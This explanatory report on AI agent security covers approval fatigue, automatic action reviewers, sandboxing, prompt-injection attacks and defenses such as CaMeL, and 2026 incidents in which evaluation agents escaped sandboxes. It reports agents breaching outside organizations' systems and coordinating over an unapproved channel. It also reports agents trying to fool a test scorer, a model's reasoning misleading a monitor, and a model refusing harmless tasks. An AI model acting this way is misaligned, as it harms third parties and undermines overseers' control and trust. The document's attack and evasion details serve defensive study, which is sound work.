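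Frequent approval prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approvals. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands, and many of these rules covered every Python program. Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or contact a server. Companies can limit these modes and rules by setting requirements that employees can't override, as OpenAI (2026) does for its own staff.

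### How automatic review works

In automatic review, a separate model call decides whether to approve an action. When Codex needs to act outside its sandbox, a second agent considers the user's intent, the likely effect and a written policy. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only who approves a request and doesn't enlarge the sandbox or turn on network access.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped for the user in three.

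Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that works in two stages. A fast first stage gives only a yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. On ordinary traffic, adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized, it raised the share the system missed from 6.6 to 17 percent.

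When the reviewer missed a dangerous action, it had usually recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a pull request is not consent to overwrite the branch's history.

The two companies also give their reviewers different information. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This prevents the agent from arguing for its own action and keeps out instructions planted in tool results, which makes prompt injection harder. But the reviewer may be unable to determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job 123, for instance, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer also receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, so it has more context but also more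 text that could mislead it.

Both companies publish error rates:

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions beyond the user's authorization | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | 1,053 commands from the study with paid testers | 11% |
| Claude Code | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
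| Codex | Synthetic actions beyond the user's authorization | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections, three types of attack | 0.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections, all types | 9.8% |

The table can't show which reviewer is better, because the tests differ and Anthropic improved its reviewer between them. The 17 percent comes from about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which Claude Code's automatic mode did worse, failing to stop most of the unauthorized actions.

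Even a low error rate can matter when an agent takes many actions. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, with 17 percent of dangerous actions missed and 0.4 percent of harmless ones blocked, the reviewer would stop about eight dangerous actions, let about two run and block about 40 harmless ones. If an agent made four separate dangerous attempts and the misses were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.83⁴, or about 53 percent. Both runtimes therefore interrupt the agent after three denials in a row, which keeps it from trying variations indefinitely.

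Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have worked on different kinds of tasks.

Trębacz and colleagues caution that automatic review does not guarantee security or defend against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

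### Does isolation allow more autonomy?

More autonomy usually means more risk, because an agent that stops less often gives people fewer chances to prevent a mistake. A simple estimate of the expected damage is

*L* = *n* · *q* · *m* · *D*,

where *n* is the number of actions, *q* the share that are harmful, *m* the share of harmful actions that get past review, and *D* the average damage from each of these. Approval prompts and automatic reviewers reduce *m*, while isolation reduces *D*. If a sandbox cuts the average damage to a tenth, an agent can take ten times as many actions at the same expected cost.

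Strong isolation can give an agent more autonomy. In one of Claude Code's modes, commands inside the sandbox run without a permission prompt, although deny rules still apply. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in its internal use by 84 percent. It didn't report how many harmful actions occurred with and without the sandbox, so the figure measures the gain in autonomy but not the effect on safety.

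An average can also hide a rare disaster. Sandboxes have flaws, and several attempts at isolation failed in 2026. People may offset the safety gain by giving agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives its agents enough access to take down one of its internal services, a level of access it would have rejected a year earlier.

The right balance also depends on who uses the agent. A developer can often judge a shell command, but many Cowork users can't, so in Cowork Anthropic relies on a fixed boundary instead of asking users to approve each command.

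Isolation helps least when the task is to affect the outside world. The invoicing agent can do nearly all its work in a sandbox and needs to act outside it only for the pull request, while an agent that answers customers' e-mail has to do so with every message. Its runtime could restrict the recipients. It could also let the agent write only drafts, but then a person has to read and send each one, which brings back the problem of approval fatigue.

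## Prompt injection: risk from components that are safe apart

Suppose an e-mail assistant can read its user's private mail, read messages from strangers and send replies. A stranger e-mails it an instruction to forward some of the private mail to them. If the model follows this instruction, it outputs an ordinary call to the sending tool. The user has given the assistant that tool and the credentials for it, so the permission checks pass and the stranger receives the mail. The leak requires all three abilities, each of which is acceptable alone.

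### Instructions and data in one sequence

The runtime joins the system prompt, the user's request and the stranger's message into one sequence of tokens. It usually marks where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too. The model is trained to give more weight to the user's text than to a tool result, which makes an injected instruction less likely to work, but the stranger's tokens can still make a tool call more probable.

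The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a stranger as part of a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that language models have no comparably reliable way to follow instructions in one kind of text while ignoring them in another.

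Some instructions in incoming mail are legitimate, so deleting every instruction wouldn't solve the problem. For example, a user might tell the assistant to do whatever a colleague requests in her latest message. Whether the assistant should follow an instruction depends on who has authority over the task, which can't be determined from the wording alone.

Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim.

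### The confused deputy

Computer security had a similar problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory to record usage statistics. Users could name a file for its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

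The operating system allowed this because the compiler, unlike the user, had permission to write there. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own license, and couldn't specify which one it was using. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a resource and authorize its use. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing file.

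The e-mail assistant is a confused deputy when it uses its user's authority to carry out a stranger's request. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized. Giving the assistant capabilities wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because it needs one for the mailbox and one for sending, and the model that decides how to use them has read the stranger's text.

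### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) proposes a guideline for identifying the dangerous combination, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on it with a second.

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to text or images that an attacker could control | Ability to process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Access to the user's private data | Access to sensitive systems or private data |
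| Effect | Ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak data | Ability to change state or communicate externally |
| Advice | Never combine all three | Allow at most two in a session, or require supervision |

Meta's conditions are broader than the trifecta. An agent that deletes a company's records on a stranger's instruction may fall outside the trifecta because it leaks nothing, but it meets all three of Meta's conditions.

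The e-mail assistant could satisfy Meta's rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, working without private data, or sending mail only to trusted recipients. A person could also check each draft. Meta allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its external connection before it opens internal systems.

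Removing an agent's tool for sending data may not be enough to prevent external communication. Willison points out that any web request can carry data out, including one that loads an image.

The invoicing agent also has all three properties, because it reads a stranger's issue, can access private code and uploads a pull request. The developer's approval provides the supervision Meta requires. But Anthropic's study with paid testers found that approval is a weak safeguard, and Meta acknowledges that people may confirm a warning without thinking.

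An agent that satisfies the rule can still be unsafe. For example, an assistant that can't send anything could still give its user a false summary because of an injected instruction. Meta treats this as a less serious outcome that the rule doesn't cover.

### Third-party tools, memory and subagents

Users can create the dangerous combination without noticing, by connecting tools from different suppliers one at a time. A single tool can also provide the whole combination. Willison describes a GitHub server for the Model Context Protocol that could read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests.

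A malicious tool description can be worse than a malicious message because it becomes part of the preamble, which the model reads at every step even if it never calls the tool. The supplier can also change the description after the user has checked it. A third-party skill carries similar risks and may also include scripts. Loading descriptions and skills only on demand reduces the model's exposure to them but doesn't make their contents trustworthy. Barbaste and colleagues found that marketplaces for skills and plugins have appeared, along with measures to secure what they distribute.

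Long-term memory can carry an injection into later sessions. If the assistant saves a stranger's request as a user preference, the runtime may load it in a later session along with the user's real preferences. That session might contain no outside messages, so a developer who applied the Rule of Two to each session separately could miss the danger. A note based on untrusted text should count as untrusted input whenever the runtime loads it, which requires the runtime to have recorded the note's source.

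Compaction can cause the same problem within one session. A summary may list the user's request and the stranger's instruction without recording who wrote which.

An injection can also work through subagents. Willison's posts tagged “lethal-trifecta” cover an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated against Google's coding tool Antigravity. A malicious web page led the main agent to collect credentials and code, and a browser subagent then sent them to an outside site.

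### Training the model and filtering its input

Defenses can change the model, its input or the system around it. Developers can train the model to prioritize authorized instructions. They can also use a classifier to detect suspicious text in the input, or they can remove instructions from untrusted text, mark it as untrusted or repeat the user's request after it. Both approaches still rely on a model to distinguish instructions from data.

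Researchers often test these defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. It also has 35 attacker goals and places injected instructions for them in tool results. A useful test measures both the share of attacks that succeed and the share of tasks the agent still completes.

Training a model to resist injections can work less well on one benchmark than on another. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way. Attacks succeeded 1.9 percent of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0 percent of the time on AgentDyn's own tasks, which require the agent to adapt more as it works.

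Classifiers can reduce successful attacks, but they can also stop the agent from completing many harmless tasks. In a small AgentDojo test with two fixed attacks, *CT0* (2026) reports that one guard model cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but also cut completed harmless tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. Another guard did better on both measures, with 2 successful attacks and 22 completed tasks. Prompt-based defenses tend to be weaker at stopping attacks. *Kairos* (2026) reports that they preserved the agent's usefulness but lowered the attack success rate by at most 10.2 percentage points.

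An attack success rate of zero can be misleading, because an agent that did nothing would also resist every attack. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested AgentDojo's tool filter, which limits the tools available for a task, in the banking setting. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 86.6 percent without the filter.

The larger problem is that real attackers can study a defense and adapt to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

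### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final response. Participants could see the conversation, knew the target action and could revise an attack after seeing how the agent responded.

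The table compares some of these results with tests that used fixed attacks. None of these agents had an added defense.

| Test | Model | Could attackers adapt? | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | about 12,000 | 0.5% |
| Public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | about 19,600 | 8.5% |
| AgentDojo, banking | DeepSeek-chat | No | 576 | 4.3% |
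| AgentDojo, adapted for subagents | GPT-4.1 | No | 949 | 36.1% |
| AgentDojo, adapted for subagents | Claude Fable 5 | No | 949 | 1.5% |
| AgentDojo, adapted for subagents | GPT-5.5 | No | 949 | 0.0% |

The competition tested models from 2025, and the rates for the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 come from fixed attacks. So GPT-5.5's rate of zero doesn't show that it would withstand attackers who can keep revising their attempts.

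The competition's percentages also don't measure the risk from a typical malicious e-mail. Most real attackers know less than the participants did about the agent's conversation and tools, and the total number of attempts includes early ones that participants used to explore. Each attack had only one turn to work, and most models ran without extended reasoning.

Persistent attackers can succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work. At a success rate of 0.5 percent per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In the competition, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the models did not become harder to break as the competition went on.

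### How CaMeL separates control from data

A system-level defense tries to limit what an injection can do even if a model falls for it. CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", is a prominent example from Google DeepMind. Suppose a user wants to send Maria the report she requests in her latest message, at the address she gives there. CaMeL could turn this into a short program:

```python
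mail = latest_message(sender="Maria")
address = quarantined_model("Which address does she give?", mail, EmailAddress)
title = quarantined_model("Which report does she want?", mail, Text)
send_email(to=address, attachment=find_report(title))
```

The process has five steps:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not Maria's message, and writes the program.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the message and stores it in `mail`. The privileged model never sees the contents.
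3. A second, quarantined model reads the message and extracts the address and the title. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it. These tags are CaMeL's capabilities. Because `address` came from `mail`, the interpreter also treats it as untrusted.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. If the policy trusts only known contacts and the address is new, it can block the call or require the user's approval.

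An injected instruction to forward other mail can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote it without reading the message. Willison's earlier Dual LLM design also separated the two models, but an attacker could still replace Maria's address. CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to prevent this.

Some attacks remain possible. An injection could make the quarantined model choose the wrong report, and the interpreter would send that report if the policy allowed Maria to read it. If the program has several branches, untrusted data can also determine which one runs. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and frequent requests for approval would bring back approval fatigue.

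A version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen has a similar weakness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that deceptive content on the screen could still mislead the models that interpret it, even with extra checks. The basic version used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the version with extra checks used about 6.6 times as many.

### When protected agents instruct one another

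Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an orchestrator instructed one subagent to read a database and another to send messages. All three agents used CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants, but the database contained an injected instruction.

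The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their original programs. The orchestrator then put the summary, including the injected instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that sent the applicants' data to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction as it passes between agents. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions to the privileged model and another for data that this model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the data keeps its tags when it moves to another agent.

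The protection depends on the interpreter tracking every dependency. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss some indirect ones, such as when untrusted data determines whether the program assigns a value.

### The cost in completed tasks

Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. But when *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* presents a rival system, which completed 59. The two systems needed different software to connect to the benchmark, which may have affected the comparison.

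Peters-Gill and colleagues, including one of CaMeL's designers, tested it on their version of AgentDojo with subagents. The table gives the percentage of harmless tasks completed and the percentage of 949 attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, separate CaMeL agents | Tasks, multi-CaMeL | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, separate CaMeL agents | Attacks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
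| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents involved boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the further drop in scores under multi-CaMeL as modest. That description fits Claude Fable 5, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost another 13 to 16 points. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, which lowered its scores. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1 percent without CaMeL and 84.4 percent with either separate CaMeL agents or multi-CaMeL.

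Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model had to write the program before seeing any data. A CaMeL version of the invoicing agent could respond to the failed American tests only if its program already allowed for that result. The design therefore suits routine jobs better than investigations. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a set of designs that make a similar trade-off by deliberately preventing an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

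With GPT-5.5, the separate CaMeL agents' task completion rate was 13.4 points lower, and CaMeL prevented no attacks in this test because none had succeeded without it. The defense could still be worth the lower completion rate against adaptive attackers, because an injection can't add steps to a finished program, however often the attacker rewrites the injection.

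## Incidents of 2026: which component failed

Unlike prompt injection, several serious agent incidents in 2026 happened without an attacker. Agents taking a test broke into the systems of organizations that had no part in it.

The tests were cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model attacks a practice target so that its developer can measure its capabilities. Released models usually run with cyber classifiers, which screen their input and output for prohibited hacking. Evaluators turn these off because they would block the abilities being tested. The sandbox and its network rules then have to provide most of the protection.

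### The breach of Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require an agent to exploit a security flaw. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines and copied four private code repositories. An internal research model, trained for persistence and collaboration among other things, did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

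The AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a channel that OpenAI hadn't approved. Within four hours, they found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that there were over 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack.

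OpenAI says the agents were looking to Hugging Face for solutions to the tasks, while METR's investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Either way, they were working on the assigned test. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They shared one credential for it, and agents could store information there, so the service connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. Previously unknown flaws in the service also gave the agents a route to the internet.

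Agents also came to use the service as a shared memory, though nobody had designed it for that. In May, an agent that lacked a file left a note there asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, so one agent's discovery could help agents in later runs. On July 19, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to the service.

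Tasks that agents couldn't solve made the problem worse. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks are 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model has solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they reasoned for longer, and OpenAI had given some of them much larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. Hard tasks usually take more reasoning, so these effects are difficult to separate.

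Monitoring did produce warnings, but people didn't act on them in time:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service to communicate. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On July 5, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, and a rebuilt version was running the next day.
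- On July 7, OpenAI resumed the evaluations.
- On July 8, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service.
- On July 20, after another alert, OpenAI connected its agents to the breach that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood the message board's significance by early July.

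### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In September Anthropic added a fourth, which its first search had missed.

In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret text on a fictional company's computer. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the network was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. The prompt also didn't specify which systems the agent was allowed to attack.

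| Model | Further problem in the setup | What the agent did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | The command for giving up didn't work | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's data | The token budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Entered the company's systems and, in at least one run, changed user records | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent lost access |
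| Claude Mythos 5 | None clearly identified | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The practice target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into unrelated organizations' systems | The model recognized a real company and stopped |

Detection was slow here too. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Before Anthropic disclosed that case, Rep. Casar's office had criticized the company for missing an April incident for about three months. The office saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the April incident.

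In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to failures of the harness and operations than of the model's alignment, reasoning that the prompt had misled the models into believing they were in a simulation. It withdrew much of this defense in September. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly interpreted the evidence as coming from real systems after only about 1 percent of its actions.

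Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online. This incident is even harder to blame on a network error, because the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access for a test, again without cyber safeguards. The setup lacked a limit on what the agent could do with its connection.

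### Changing the input and keeping the model

Researchers can separate the two influences by changing one and holding the other fixed. Anthropic edited the model's input at points in the original transcripts and reran the model from there.

| Model | Edit to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 69% of reruns acted on the real company's site |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | 67% acted on the site |
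| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site prohibiting access | 23% acted on the site |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A message in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% acted on the site |
| Internal research model | None | 5.5% stopped within ten actions |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 100% stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets just before the next action | 90% stopped |
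| Claude Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | 40% stopped |

The models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, so information about authorization changed its behavior, but evidence that the company was real did not. When Mythos 5 was given stronger evidence at one point that the network was real, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45 percent of reruns. The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had presented in July as an encouraging sign, now appears to have been partly luck.

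The Mythos 5 reminder also shows that an instruction can quickly lose its influence while still in the context window. A network rule would have been just as strict three turns later. Compaction had a less predictable effect on the same model. Researchers asked it at different points whether its actions might affect real systems. It almost never acknowledged this after the first compaction, but did so in about 40 percent of answers just after the second. Anthropic reports these jumps without explaining them.

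The option to give up made a large difference to the research model. When the instructions included a command for ending a broken task without a penalty, the model used it within four turns in every rerun that started from the point where it lost its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times during the real incident, but its quit command was broken. A working command might have prevented the harm in that case without any change to the model's weights.

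In a broader test of this kind, OpenAI measured how often models compromised systems outside the scope of ExploitGym, first with its brief research prompts and then with the production system prompt and harness from Codex. In preliminary experiments, the Codex setup could reduce the rate to less than 1 percent of the original. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

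Even if the share of agents that went out of bounds fell from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, that might not be enough. Ten attempts at each of the 898 tasks would still produce about nine such agents, and a single one using a shared message board could be enough to show the others how to do the same.

### Changing the model and keeping the setup

Anthropic also ran different models in a simulated version of its incidents, where the only solution was outside the permitted scope. The same flawed setup was much more dangerous with some models than with others. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 12 percent for Sonnet 5.

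These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the test software was designed to provoke bad behavior. The models that did harm also wrote that they were in a simulation, which was true in this case.

Another scenario, which tested whether models would try to leave a sandbox during ordinary programming work, gave a different ranking. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most likely to try, but its own chart shows a higher rate for the older Sonnet 4.6 (70 percent) than for Mythos 5 (59 percent).

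A gap between two models in such a test reflects the models themselves only if both have the same prompt, tools and budget. Even then, a stronger model could complete more attacks without being more inclined to attack, because completing one also takes skill. The share of runs in which each model started an attack would be a better measure of inclination.

The models in these simulations could not harm anyone outside them. Closed networks have also prevented harm in less artificial settings. On May 8, an OpenAI agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. Anthropic reviewed recent evaluations run in its own sandbox software and found none in which a model had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the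 sandbox.

### Configuration errors or persistent models

One reading of the incidents is that people made configuration errors and that better checks would have prevented them. The other is that a model that persists toward a goal will find whatever error exists. A simple formula helps to show where each applies. Let *q* be the probability that someone has left a route to outside systems open by mistake, *u* the probability that the agent does harm through an open route, and *b* the probability that it breaks through a closed boundary and does harm. The chance of harm in one run is then

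*P* = *q*·*u* + (1 − *q*)·*b*.

Anthropic's four incidents belong to the first term. The agents used a connection that was already open, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the network had been closed as intended. That error explains how the agents could reach real systems, but the simulated reruns suggest that *u* depends heavily on the model. Dividing the blame between the error and the model by percentage makes little sense, because the first term would be zero if either *q* or *u* were zero.

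The Hugging Face breach belongs mostly to the second term. OpenAI had intended to close the network, but the agents broke out by exploiting unknown flaws. Closing one route didn't stop them for long, since they were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. Checking the configuration before a test lowers *q* but does little to lower *b*, which is likely to rise as models get better at finding flaws.

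As with repeated injection attempts, even a very small *b* adds up over many thousands of runs. The risk grows faster when agents share what they find, as OpenAI's did.

Still, persistent models don't always find whatever error exists. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board didn't join the attack, and Anthropic's models often stopped when they had a clear prohibition or a way to quit. OpenAI's decisions mattered too, including the shared credential and the advice to let the June run continue.

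The two readings also overlap, because a model can learn to cross boundaries from errors in its training setup. OpenAI found that its research model had sometimes earned rewards during training for exploiting flaws in its environment when the intended tools didn't work. This kind of probing became more common over at least part of a training run that contributed to the model. The agents that revived the message board in July had also trained while the earlier board and the accidental internet access existed.

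Anthropic tested this connection by training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight production models did. But Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, and milder forms of it didn't become more common during training. Flawed training tasks are therefore a well-supported cause of some of this behavior, but probably not all of it.

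### What the developers changed

Both companies changed more than one component. The table includes measures already in place and ones the companies were still introducing when they published their plans in August and September. Anthropic also requires outside firms that test its models with reduced safeguards to follow several of its measures.

| Component | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | More training on safe agent behavior; thresholds for intervening when problems appear during training | Fewer training tasks that reward cheating; new tests that include tasks with no permitted solution |
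| Tools and shared services | Removed the package service from the affected research environment | Keep access keys for the model outside the test environment |
| Instructions and tasks | Not a main part of its plan | State what is in scope; write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming there is no access; confirm that each task is solvable |
| Isolation | Virtual machines for high-risk code; two separate layers of network limits | No internet access by default; check the network before each test; have the model try to escape under supervision first |
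| Monitoring | Examine the reasoning and actions of models in training and evaluations; alert staff at any hour | Block attempts to escape before the tool call runs, end the task and alert a person |
| Human response | Pause the activity if staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Have a person review flagged runs |

OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25, and two months later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and some of its riskier training. It had started improving its training tasks before the incidents came to light. In April it froze changes to those tasks for about a month, and it flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as opportunities to cheat.

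Descriptions of the fixes come mostly from the companies that made them. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has given METR broad access to study its four cases for an initial eight weeks.

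Monitoring has more test results behind it than the other changes. OpenAI says its new system, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents often stated in their reasoning that they were trying to deceive the scorer. The agents' records may be less reliable. According to noze, METR's investigators found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different records.

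Anthropic's results show that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. One of its monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. In the research model's case, however, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning.

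The automatic reviewer in Claude Code, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's. The reviewer's instructions permit normal activity in hacking exercises, and the research model's run looked much like one. Evaluators could therefore run two monitors, one with the model's reasoning and one without, and investigate when either raises an alarm.
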